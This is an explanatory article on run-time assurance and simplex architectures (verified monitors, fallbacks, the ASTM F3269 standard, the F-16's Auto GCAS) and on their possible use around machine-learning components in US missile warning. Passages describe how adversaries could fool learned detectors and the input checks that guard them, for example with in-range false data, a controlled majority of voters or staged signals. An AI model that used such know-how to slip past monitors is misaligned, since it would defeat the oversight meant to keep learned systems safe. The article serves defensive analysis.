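# Run-time assurance and simplex architectures for machine learning in missile warning systems

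## Missile warning, learned components and the idea of a simple safeguard

Missile warning means detecting a missile launch, estimating where the missile is going, and telling national leaders early enough for them to act. Satellites and radars supply measurements, software turns them into tracks and alerts, and people judge whether an attack is under way. Some of the U.S. software now includes machine learning, according to the company that writes it. Nobody can prove in advance that such software will behave correctly on every input. Aviation engineers face the same problem with learned software in aircraft, and one of their solutions is to pair it with a much simpler safeguard. Whether this would also work for missile warning depends on how a warning is produced and how an adversary might corrupt it.

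### From the launch to the leaders

The first sign of a missile launch is usually the heat of the rocket motor, which satellites can detect in the infrared from very high orbits. For more than fifty years, the US Defense Support Program watched for launches from geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. The Space Force retired the program's last two satellites in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) remains in service, and the Space Force is preparing to field its successors.

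Once a missile's motor burns out, most of the heat is gone, and ground radars become the main source of data. A radar sends out radio waves and times the echo, so it can follow a missile whose motor is cold, but only after the missile has climbed above the radar's horizon. The large Upgraded Early Warning Radars track intercontinental missiles and missiles launched from submarines, according to Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an overview from the public affairs office of Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment.

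Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, used open sources to trace what happens to the data next, and they caution that much of the system is classified. Signal-processing software searches the incoming data for signs of a launch, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, and generates an alert when a measurement passes a preset threshold. In the United States, at least two independent sensor systems must detect the threat before an alert goes out. When the two rely on different physics, such as infrared and radar, the practice is called dual phenomenology. The alert travels over secure channels to command centers such as the National Military Command Center, where officials compare it with other sources. Other software calculates each weapon's trajectory, likely impact point and time to impact, and checks the tracks against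 intelligence databases to help staff judge whether the alert is genuine.

Analysts verify these outputs, and only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. But if leaders want to launch before incoming warheads land, they may have only minutes. Saltini and colleagues observe that software therefore does a large part of the calculation.

A missile warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a **false warning**) or fail to report one that is (a **missed attack**). A false warning could lead a government to retaliate when it has not been attacked. A missed attack takes away the warning time that the system exists to provide.

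The two errors pull against each other. Suppose the software gives every event a score *s* and reports an attack when *s* exceeds a threshold *t*. Then:

- false-warning rate = P(*s* > *t* | no attack)
- missed-attack rate = P(*s* ≤ *t* | attack)

Raising *t* lowers the first rate and raises the second. Lowering both at once requires a score that better separates attacks from harmless events. Harmless events are far more common than attacks. Albon notes that the Defense Support Program's sensors picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions. As a hypothetical example, if satellites detected 1,000 harmless heat sources a day and the software misjudged one in 10,000, it would produce a false report every ten days on average. Even a small error rate can therefore produce regular false reports, which is one reason to require a second sensor.

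### Machine learning in the ground system

Machine learning is attractive because it may achieve a better score. In the United States it enters through FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), the Space Force's new ground system for missile warning satellites. FORGE consists of a framework of hardware and platform software, the mission data processing that runs on it, the command and control of the satellites, and the ground stations that relay their signals. Lt. Col. Dan Groller, who manages the program, told Sodders that the legacy system could not handle the volume of data that planned constellations in lower orbits will send. Hypersonic weapons are also making the targets harder, since they can maneuver and are difficult to track.

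SciTec, a defense software company that Firefly Aerospace now owns, writes the data processing. It won the work in August 2022 after a 12-month prototype competition. On 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron, at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, accepted the processing for operational use. In the announcement by SciTec (2025), its executive director Matt McHugh spoke of "AI/ML throughout the stack" and said the new processing dramatically increased the system's sensitivity, so that operators could detect more and stealthier threats sooner and track them longer.

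This is a vendor's claim about its own product. SciTec published no detection rate or false-warning rate with it, and did not say which functions are learned. Greater sensitivity also has to be judged alongside the false-warning rate, because lowering the threshold *t* makes any detector more sensitive. The Space Force's own accounts are more reserved, and neither command mentioned AI. Space Systems Command described improved sensor processing, extended tracking and faster threat detection, while Space Operations Command, speaking for the operators, described more accuracy at a faster cadence. SciTec's claim is still plausible, because Firefly Aerospace (2026) announced a separate Air Force research contract under which SciTec will apply deep learning to detecting and tracking targets, though that contract does not concern a nuclear warning system.

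It is unclear whether FORGE's processing is used for nuclear warning yet. Its first user, the 11th squadron, works with a center at Buckley that concentrates on theater-level events and technical intelligence. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron has what Sodders calls the "no-fail mission", the round-the-clock warning on which the country relies. In an article apparently from spring 2025, she wrote that FORGE would support that squadron by early 2027. As of early October 2026, the Space Force does not appear to have announced that FORGE is supporting the squadron or that the date has changed.

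The FORGE framework reached the 2nd squadron before SciTec's data processing did. An earlier report, DefenseScoop's *Space Force embraces incremental approach to fielding new missile warning ground segment* (2025), listed the squadron among the units where FORGE was already operational, but those units had only the framework. Full replacement of the old ground system is further off. Groller told Breaking Defense, for *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025), that FORGE would take over the strategic warning mission completely once its command-and-control part was in the field, which he expected in 2028. The new processing can support the squadron before the old system is retired.

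FORGE now takes in data from a wide-field-of-view satellite launched in 2022, according to a Firefly Aerospace announcement reported in Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite*. The Space Force also plans to feed in ground-radar data and correlate it with satellite detections. SciTec will design a common architecture for upgrading ground-based radars, according to Firefly Aerospace's *Firefly's SciTec Awarded $94 Million U.S. Space Force Contract* (2026). The company did not name the radars.

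Informed observers disagree about whether any of this amounts to AI in nuclear command and control. In July 2025, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that integration was already under way, partly because the head of US Strategic Command had called AI central to modernizing how the system collects and processes data. Two months later, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. His article appeared shortly before SciTec's announcement. The disagreement is partly about which systems count as nuclear command and control. Shanahan regarded AI in neighboring systems as all but certain, and he worried that leaders might not know it had shaped their understanding of events. FORGE's processing at the 11th squadron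 could count as a neighboring system, but at the 2nd squadron it would be hard to call it anything but part of nuclear warning.

### Why a learned component is hard to verify

A **learned component** is the machine-learning part of a system. Engineers cannot verify its behavior in advance because of how they make it. In ordinary software, a programmer writes a rule, such as one that reports a heat source if it stays above a certain brightness for a certain number of seconds. A reviewer can read that rule, trace it to a written requirement and test it on both sides of each limit. To make a learned component, engineers choose a general mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, then run a training procedure that changes the numbers until the function's outputs match a set of labeled examples. The result may perform better than any rule a person could write, but no single number corresponds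 to a requirement, so a reviewer learns very little from reading them all.

Testing cannot fill the gap. Even a small infrared image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 possible brightness levels per pixel, can take 256^4096 forms, or roughly 10^9864, and a test campaign can sample only a tiny fraction of them. Good test results do support predictions about new inputs if those inputs resemble the tested ones. That condition may not hold for missile warning. Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, the event that matters most, so the examples have to come from test flights, space launches, shorter-range missiles used in regional wars, and simulation.

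The software also keeps changing. SciTec advertises continuous delivery of enhancements to the operational system, and Groller told Sodders, "By design we should never be done." Continuous updates make sense against a changing threat, but they complicate verification, because retraining a component produces a new function, and evidence about the old one does not automatically apply to it.

### Deception on purpose

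Everything so far would apply even if errors arose only by chance. A missile warning system also has to work against adversaries, who may want to cause a false alarm or a missed attack. A **spoofed attack picture** is warning data that an adversary has arranged to show an attack that is not happening or to hide one that is. Adversaries can produce one in broadly three ways, which call for different defenses.

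An adversary can craft *inputs that exploit the model*. Training leaves a learned component with sensitivities its designers did not intend and may not know about. A change to the input that looks trivial to a person, or that a hand-written rule would ignore, can push the output across the threshold. The fault is in the learned component, so a different detector might well get the right answer from the same data.

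With *false data inserted upstream*, someone who gains access to the network, a ground station or the processing chain adds fabricated measurements, or substitutes them for real ones, before the data reach the learned component. The component may classify these measurements perfectly and still produce a false warning, because they convincingly record a launch that never happened. The natural defenses are access control and authentication. FORGE's sponsors have plainly made an effort here. Space Systems Command quotes a cyber-squadron official who says that the designers treated cybersecurity as foundational from the first day.

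In an attack with *staged physical signals*, the adversary creates a real heat source or radar echo, and the sensor measures it accurately. Every part of the system can work as designed, and the system can still wrongly conclude that the source is an attacking missile, or that it is harmless. Decoys that travel alongside warheads are the familiar example, and missile defense radars already run algorithms to tell the two apart. Encryption and proof that nobody tampered with the data don't help against staged signals, because the data are authentic.

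Inserted data and staged signals would be a problem even for a warning system without machine learning. Machine learning adds the first route and some uncertainty about how the component will respond to the other two. An adversary can also combine the routes, for example by shaping a physical decoy to exploit a known weakness in the model.

The people at the end of the warning chain can catch errors, but Shanahan warns that people under extreme time pressure tend to over-trust machines. Shanahan also warns that errors from flawed models or adversarial manipulation could spread through connected systems.

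### The simple safeguard

If nobody can verify the learned component, engineers can still try to verify something small alongside it. In **run-time assurance**, a simple, verified **monitor** checks the learned component during operation and gives control to an equally well-verified **fallback** when the check fails. The original form of this idea is the **simplex architecture**. In an aircraft, a learned controller might fly while the monitor compares height and speed with fixed limits, and a plain autopilot takes over before the aircraft crosses them. The safety argument then depends on the monitor and the fallback, which are simple enough to analyze, so the learned component can be as complicated as its designers like. Missile warning creates problems for both. The monitor would have to recognize a spoofed attack picture, and there may be no measurement for that as simple as height. The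 fallback, presumably a conventional detector, might only restore the performance that the learned component was meant to improve.

No public document appears to describe such a wrapper around a learned component in any country's nuclear warning system. The checks that Saltini and colleagues report in the American system are preset thresholds, agreement between independent sensors, and human review. These test whether an alert is believable, not whether a particular piece of software should stay in control at run time. Because so much of the system is classified, the lack of a public description is only weak evidence that no wrapper exists.

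## How a simplex architecture keeps a control system safe

The simplex architecture began as a way to upgrade a control system's software while the system is running. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes its use in plasma-enhanced chemical vapor deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (1998), by the same four authors, explains that computer control should make machines easy to improve, but every change to the software risks a failure. The architecture was developed at the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

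In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha, one of the four, examined the more general question of whether software becomes more reliable when developers divide their effort among several versions of it. The answer depends on how they combine the versions. Foo, summarizing the paper in slides of the same title, says that diversity matters less than a simple, reliable core that can carry out the critical functions. Crenshaw (2008) describes the simplex architecture as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

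### One control cycle

A control system measures a machine, computes a command and sends it to the motors, brakes or valves, often many times a second. The machine's state, written x, is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as its position and speed. A **safe state** lies within limits that the designers fixed in advance. For a car approaching a wall, a safe state is any state in which it has not hit the wall.

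This is too weak a test for a monitor, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but it is too late to save it. The monitor therefore has to check a smaller set, the **recoverable region** R, which contains only the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. One cycle then runs as follows:

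1. Sensors measure the current state x.
2. The learned component proposes a command u_L.
3. The monitor uses a model of the machine, F, to predict the next state, x′ = F(x, u_L).
4. If x′ lies in R, the switch passes u_L to the machine. Otherwise the switch sends the fallback's command.

Designers choose a set of safe states, R, so that the fallback controller, starting anywhere in R, keeps the system in R. If the system is in R and the monitor accepts the learned controller's proposed action, the next state is also in R because the monitor has checked that it will be. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback keeps the system in R. By applying this reasoning at every step, engineers can prove that a system that starts in R never leaves it.

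The proof doesn't depend on how the learned component works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore change that component without repeating the safety verification. This would suit software that is revised continuously, such as FORGE's. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, builds on this separation of verified from unverified parts.

### The shape of the recoverable region

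For a fairly simple machine, engineers can work out a recoverable region in advance and store it as a formula. A common choice is an ellipsoid, the set of states for which

xᵀPx ≤ 1

The entries of x are now deviations from a desired state, such as upright and motionless, and P is a symmetric table of numbers. A large number on the diagonal of P means the corresponding quantity can deviate only a little. The numbers off the diagonal link pairs of quantities, so the formula can rate a pole that is leaning left but swinging back upright as less dangerous than one that is leaning left and still falling, even if their angles and speeds are equal in size.

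Hobbs and colleagues give an example with a mass whose position x₁ and velocity x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. The fallback applies an acceleration of −x₁ − x₂, which acts like a spring and a damper. For this fallback they use

xᵀPx = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

At position 0.6 and velocity 0.6 the formula gives 0.9, so the state is inside the region. At 0.9 and 0.9 the mass is still within both limits, but the formula gives about 2.0. The mass is moving outward too fast for the fallback to stop it before it passes position 1.

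If the actuator can deliver the fallback's commands, xᵀPx changes at a rate of −0.2x₁² − 2x₂² under the fallback. This rate is negative everywhere except at rest in the desired position, so a state inside the ellipsoid stays inside. P therefore also depends on the fallback and the machine, and a weaker fallback or a different machine would need a new P.

An ellipsoid usually leaves out some states that the fallback could recover, and for complicated machines engineers may not be able to compute a useful region. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback in every cycle and check whether the predicted path stays safe and ends in a state known to be safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that this is often easier to compute, but that small errors matter more the further ahead the simulation runs.

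### A braking example

A monitor's limit follows from what the fallback can do. Suppose a vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle, and its fallback is to brake as hard as it can. At speed v and deceleration a, the vehicle stops in v²/(2a). Phan, Grosu and colleagues use this formula for a small rover in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. At 20 m/s, with 5 m/s² of braking, the vehicle needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop.

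If half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of braking, the vehicle travels another 10 m at full speed. The monitor must therefore trip 50 m from the obstacle. This distance is its **trigger threshold**, the limit at which it hands over control. The threshold is set inside the safety limit, which here is contact with the obstacle. It rises steeply with speed. At 30 m/s it would be 105 m, with 90 m for braking and 15 m for the delay.

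If the distance sensor reads 30 m too high, the monitor trips when the reading falls to 50 m, but the obstacle is only 20 m away. The vehicle travels 10 m during the delay, brakes fully for the remaining 10 m, and hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s. The monitor applied the correct rule and the fallback braked as designed, but the guarantee was for a vehicle 50 m from the obstacle, not 20 m.

If engineers knew that the sensor could be wrong by up to 30 m, they could raise the threshold to 80 m. Hobbs and colleagues describe a general version, in which the model includes a disturbance of limited size and the safety proof must hold for every disturbance within the limit. The extra margin reduces performance, because the learned component would give up control at 80 m even when the sensor was accurate. The method also depends on a trustworthy limit, and a limit based on ordinary sensor faults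 may not cover measurements that an adversary has falsified.

### Giving control back

In the early simplex designs, a learned component that proposed an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. Neural Simplex, the version by Phan and colleagues, retrains the learned component while it is disabled and then returns control to it automatically.

The condition for returning control to the learned controller has to be stricter than the condition for letting it keep control, or the system would keep switching between the two controllers. The rover used by Phan and colleagues has a top speed of 0.8 m/s, from which it needs 0.2 m to stop. With a safety distance of 0.2 m and a small allowance for gaps between its sensors, the rover at top speed switches to the backup controller if the next step would bring it within 0.41 m of an obstacle. It switches back only when the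 nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. Phan and colleagues also describe a method that simulates the learned controller for several steps and returns control to it only if no new handover occurs in the simulation.

While the fallback drives, the learned component keeps proposing commands that the rover does not carry out. The training procedure simulates each command and penalizes those that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region. Phan and colleagues ran the system from 10,000 random starting positions, and the fallback took over in 456 of them. They then tested the learned component alone from 1,000 starting positions, before and after retraining. The runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the runs in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

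Progress was uneven, with the number of runs that timed out rising from 35 to 50 before falling to 22. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the figures mainly measure improvement on the course used for training. Even so, retraining made handovers rarer without weakening the safety argument, because the monitor kept checking every command.

### Checking the fallback's plan as it goes

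Proving a fallback correct in advance can be harder than building one that usually works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines under computer control.

In each cycle, the fallback extends the learned component's command into a complete plan. The plan might steer a car to the side of the road and stop it. The monitor then simulates the whole plan. If every predicted state is safe, the machine carries out the first command and the monitor stores the rest. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine follows the last plan that passed.

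Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the learned component and the fallback produce, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. A monitor that rejected every new plan would meet this condition but would be useless. They therefore also prove that the learned component keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable and the fallback and the monitor are as good as possible.

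In one simulation by Mehmood and colleagues, neural networks steered 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle from different sides. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew alone, but with Black-Box Simplex all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. The method needs an accurate model of the system and enough computing power to check plans in time. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider the need for a model overly burdensome, since conventional control theory needs one too.

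### Making the smallest correction

A simplex switch is abrupt. One moment the learned component is driving, and the next the vehicle is braking at full force. A barrier-function filter intervenes gradually by changing the proposed command as little as safety allows. Hobbs and colleagues write the machine's motion as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, and describe the safe region with a function h(x) that is positive inside the region and zero on its edge. In every cycle the filter solves this problem:

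- minimize ‖u − u_L‖² over the commands u that the machine can carry out,
- subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first line keeps the command close to the learned component's proposal. In the second line, the term with ∇h(x) is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The constraint lets the system approach the edge, but more and more slowly, and at the edge h may not fall further.

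The braking vehicle makes this concrete. Let D be the distance to the obstacle and ignore the delay. A suitable function is h = 10D − v², which reaches zero when the remaining distance exactly equals the stopping distance. With α(h) = h, the constraint becomes

u ≤ h/(2v) − 5

where u is the acceleration in m/s². Suppose the learned component asks for an acceleration of 2 m/s² while the vehicle travels at 20 m/s. The filter's response depends on the distance:

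| Distance to obstacle | Highest acceleration allowed | Command sent |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 5 m/s² | 2 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 60 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 50 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

Finding a suitable h is the hard part, but once engineers have one, the filter in principle needs no separate fallback. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend keeping a fallback in case the optimization finds no solution. The method also requires commands that can vary by degrees, such as braking force. A decision to issue an attack alert is closer to yes or no, which leaves little room for a small correction.

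### Two machines with neural networks

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies the architecture to two physical machines. The first was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a pole hinged at the arm's end. Its state consists of the angles of the arm and pole and their speeds. A neural network with 769 parameters balanced the pole, and a standard proportional controller served as the fallback.

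P comes from an optimization method that searches for the largest ellipsoid of states from which the fallback can restore balance. The monitor switches to the fallback when xᵀPx reaches 1 and returns control to the network when the value drops below 0.1. Computing that value took less than half a microsecond, whereas a full control cycle, including the network, took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. The monitor also checks that the network's output has arrived on time. After a strong push, the network drove the pendulum toward instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which restored balance, and the network then took over again.

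The full proof does not fully cover the pendulum because its monitor checks the current state without predicting the next one. A single bad command could in principle carry the pendulum too far before the monitor reacts. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but they left out the prediction because computing time was tight and their ellipsoid was a cautious underestimate. They never saw the problem in their experiments. They also tested states on the ellipsoid's edge while varying the model's parameters by 5 percent. The fallback recovered all of them, but testing a sample of states cannot prove that it always would.

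The second machine was a four-wheeled rover that drove along a corridor about 20 m long. Its dynamics were harder to model with equations, so the monitor used distance zones instead of an ellipsoid. A lidar measured the distances ahead and to both sides with laser light and sent them to the monitor. As an obstacle came closer, the fallback first limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover until a person approved a restart.

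Nesti and colleagues tested the zones by driving the rover toward a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and it stopped without a collision. They also threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, which triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They then simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover weaved more than usual, but the speed limits held and it reached the end of the corridor.

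These are demonstrations, and the paper gives no failure rates. The side zones were kept small because wider ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor two meters wide. The simulated attack changed only the network's output, so it tested protection against bad commands but not against false lidar measurements.

### The F-16's automatic recovery

The best example of run-time assurance in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16s in the fall of 2014. Auto GCAS has a pilot in place of the learned component, and it takes over when the pilot is about to fly into the ground.

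Hobbs and colleagues classify the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System as a simulation-based simplex architecture. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery and compares it with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the path meets the buffered terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear. The designers chose a single fixed maneuver because they could verify it in advance and pilots already knew it from training.

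In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called on him three times to recover. Around the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system clearly saved the aircraft, but one save does not show how often it fails. Hobbs and colleagues also mention a reliability of 98 percent, without explaining what counted as a failure.

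The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. False alarms were a particular worry. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study to find the right moment to intervene, pilots dived toward the ground and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers decided that the system should intervene with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, by which time an alert pilot would already have reacted.

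Auto GCAS stays inactive during landing and aerial refueling, at very low speeds, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. These exclusions limit its **coverage**, meaning the operating conditions in which both a verified monitor and a verified fallback are available.

### What the guarantee assumes

The safety proof depends on four premises, which are easier to satisfy in some machines than in others.

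The monitor must have access to the true state. Phan and colleagues assume that it does, but warn that reconstructing the full state from partial measurements is prone to error. The designers of Auto GCAS had to consider a failed navigation unit, which could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Engineers guard against such failures by checking for missing signals and for values outside a reasonable range, but an adversary who falsifies measurements can keep them within that range.

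Engineers must also model the physics correctly. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine behaves, so that the original simplex design no longer suits it. If worn brakes slowed the vehicle in the earlier example at only 4 m/s², it would need 60 m to stop, including 10 m for the delay, and a monitor that tripped at 50 m would be too late. In missile warning, physics describes a missile's flight well, but there is no comparable equation for whether a government will launch one.

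A safe action has to be available at the moment of the handover. A rover can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its fallback might fly in circles clear of other traffic. In another case study, on an automated insulin pump, Phan and colleagues had the fallback turn the pump off. Turning it off couldn't reverse an overdose already in the body, so the monitor had to act before the overdose. Missile warning has no obvious equivalent of stopping, because staying silent risks a missed attack and raising an alert risks a false warning.

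Finally, the learned component must not be able to bypass the switch. Nesti and colleagues used a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated parts, to run the neural network separately from the monitor and the fallback. On both machines, only the protected part could send commands to the motors. The hypervisor also reserved memory and processor time, so that a fault in the network's software could not deprive the monitor of them. Mehmood and colleagues suggest going further by running the unverified controllers on separate hardware. In a warning system, the isolation would have to extend to the operators' screens, because operators could act on an alert they saw before the monitor rejected it.

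## What the aviation standard on run-time assurance requires

The published standard for this architecture is F3269, a voluntary standard from ASTM International. Aircraft makers normally get software approved using evidence they gather before flight, such as written requirements, code traced to those requirements, and tests. Under F3269, run-time assurance is another route to approval for components for which they cannot produce this evidence, including machine learning and commercial products whose source code they cannot obtain.

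ASTM approved the first edition of its standard on run-time assurance in September 2017 and replaced it in July 2021 with the current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM still listed that edition as active in March 2026, and GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, listed nothing newer in June.

The 2017 edition dealt with the flight behavior of unmanned aircraft, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, based a taxiing demonstration on it. ASTM's marked-up comparison, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), shows that the monitor, which originally watched the state of the aircraft, may now watch the learned component's output as well or instead. ASTM also added that the method may suit crewed aircraft and aviation ground systems. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of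 the group that drafted the revision, write in *ASTM F3269* that engineers could also apply the method to a sensor-fusion algorithm, which combines measurements from several sensors. Sensor fusion is closer to missile warning than an autopilot is, but the standard does not cover missile warning, so any use there would be by analogy.

In F3269, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" an option. Several provisions that would matter a great deal for missile warning are only recommendations.

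### From the sensors to the output

Data first reach an **input manager**, which prepares them for the monitor and the fallback. Some data arrive *assured*, meaning there is sufficient evidence of an acceptable level of rigor. The rest are unassured, and the monitor and the fallback may not use them directly.

The input manager must condition all unassured data, which means dropping invalid values, forcing values into range or marking them as out of range. It must also check all data, assured or not, for what ASTM calls dynamic consistency, by comparing independent measurements against a known model of behavior. If an altimeter shows a climb of 50 meters in ten seconds while the vertical-speed sensor shows level flight, at least one is wrong. Each output must carry a description of its quality, such as its accuracy and age.

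The monitor must use its input data to detect behavior indicating that the system will leave its safe state. When that behavior crosses the trigger threshold, the monitor selects a fallback. It must also be able to switch from one fallback to another and return control to the learned component. If a design has several monitors, the designer must add an arbitrator to settle conflicts between them. If it has several fallbacks, the designer must rank them, for example by putting the one with the least risky outcome first.

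The switch is deliberately simple. Only the monitor controls it, and it must pass on output from exactly one source at all times. The designer must ensure that switching sources does not itself cause a harmful jolt.

The fallback must have its output ready when it is selected and must keep the system within its safety limits. It may accept only assured data from the input manager. The monitor also gets its data from the input manager, so a false measurement that gets past the input manager can cause errors in both the monitor and the fallback at once.

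### Where the protection applies

ASTM gives a formula for coverage, the conditions in which both a verified monitor and a verified fallback are available. Let D_F1, D_F2 and so on be the sets of operating conditions in which each fallback provably keeps the system safe, and let D_M1, D_M2 and so on be the sets in which each monitor provably detects misbehavior. Then:

D_RTA = (D_F1 ∪ D_F2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

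The symbol ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only what two sets have in common. The designer must determine D_RTA and ensure that the system operates only inside it.

Take a hypothetical drone that should fly at any height up to 120 meters. It has two monitors and one fallback:

- Monitor 1 uses a laser altimeter, and engineers have proved it from 0 to 40 meters.
- Monitor 2 uses air pressure and satellite navigation, and they have proved it from 60 to 120 meters.
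- The fallback is a plain hovering controller, which they have proved from 20 to 100 meters.

The monitors together cover 0 to 40 and 60 to 120 meters. The fallback covers only 20 to 40 and 60 to 100 meters of that, so the drone may use its learned component in only half of its intended range. Between 40 and 60 meters the fallback would work, but no monitor could be relied on to trigger it, so the drone could not climb from the lower band to the upper one under its learned component. Below 20 meters a monitor would detect a problem, but there would be no proven fallback to switch to. Nagarajan and colleagues say the designer can either develop new monitors and fallbacks for such gaps or forbid operation in them.

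The formula leaves out time, which ASTM handles in a separate requirement. The designer must quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The trigger threshold has to allow for these delays, as in the earlier braking example.

An aircraft operator can comply with the coverage rule by keeping the aircraft on the ground, but a missile warning system has to watch continuously while an adversary chooses when and how to attack. Its engineers would have to prove coverage for every kind of event they let the learned component judge, and not use the component for any other kind.

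### Four ways a handover can go

ASTM describes four scenarios, and all of them begin with the learned component in control. Suppose an aircraft must never exceed 30 m/s, and its designers set the trigger threshold at 27 m/s.

| Scenario | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a | The speed stays below 27 m/s | The learned component keeps control |
| b | The speed reaches 28 m/s and the fallback brings it down to 26 m/s | The learned component takes over again once its own commands are acceptable |
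| c | The speed reaches 28 m/s and the fallback can only hold it there, or the learned component keeps asking for too much | The fallback stays in control and the aircraft remains safe |
| d | The fallback cannot hold the speed, which passes 30 m/s | The run-time assurance system has failed |

Scenario c counts as safe operation, and ASTM puts no limit on how long it may last. Nagarajan and colleagues note that a fallback may perform less well than the component it replaces, as long as it is safe throughout that component's range of operation. A system could therefore comply while running on its fallback for most of its life. In an aircraft, this reduces speed or comfort. In missile warning, performance is harder to separate from safety, because a less capable detector may miss an attack.

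### How good the parts must be

Aviation grades development evidence by the harm a failure could do, from level A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to level E for those whose failure has no effect on safety. ASTM requires designers to develop the protecting parts to the level assigned in a safety assessment. Nagarajan and colleagues say more bluntly that those parts need the same level as the function the learned component performs. If that function is at level A, the input manager, monitor, switch and fallback must be too.

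Run-time assurance therefore requires the same standard of proof, but for other parts of the system. This helps only if those parts are simple enough to verify. The 2017 edition advised designers to keep the fallback's commands as simple as practicable, but the best practices in the 2021 edition do not include that advice.

ASTM also recommends choosing a trigger threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate, and writing that rate into the specification. A false alarm here means a needless handover, not a false warning of an attack. According to the 2017 edition, false alarms undermine users' confidence and make operations less efficient. ASTM sets no figure for the rate, and a suitable one would depend heavily on the use. Suppose a monitor checks ten times a second and trips wrongly once in a million checks. About 3.5 percent of one-hour flights would then include a needless handover,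 but a warning system running all year would have about 315.

The standard also recommends, but does not require, that designers avoid using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed component. A bad component can produce useless output without crossing any of the safety limits that the monitor enforces, and frequent handovers give the fallback more chances to fail. In the 2017 edition, ASTM treated repeated use of the fallback during one mission as a possible sign that the component was not working properly.

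### Faults, corruption and deception

The standard's data checks are good at catching faults. One of ASTM's examples is a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees, which must be an error even though the number format can hold values in the billions. Others are garbled message frames, wrong parity bits and data that arrive at the wrong rate. An adversary can pass all of these checks. For example, a false heading of 90 degrees is in range, and anyone able to write a message can work out the correct parity for it.

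Consistency checks are harder to fool, because the adversary has to falsify related measurements so that they agree. A fake launch inserted into satellite data would need a believable trajectory and a heat signature that grows and fades as a real motor's would. This takes knowledge and effort, but the physics of rockets is publicly known.

Voting among redundant sources helps as long as most of them are accurate. If three altimeters read 100, 101 and 160 meters, taking the middle value gives 101 and discards the false reading. If an adversary controls two of them and sets both to 160, the middle value is 160. Averaging is weaker, since a single false reading of 160 raises the result to about 120. ASTM mentions voting and estimation as options but requires neither.

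None of these methods helps against staged physical signals, because the sensors measure those signals accurately. However, the monitor can catch a bad output caused by an input that exploits the model, if that output crosses a limit and the monitor's own data are sound. This works because the monitor's check does not depend on why the learned component went wrong.

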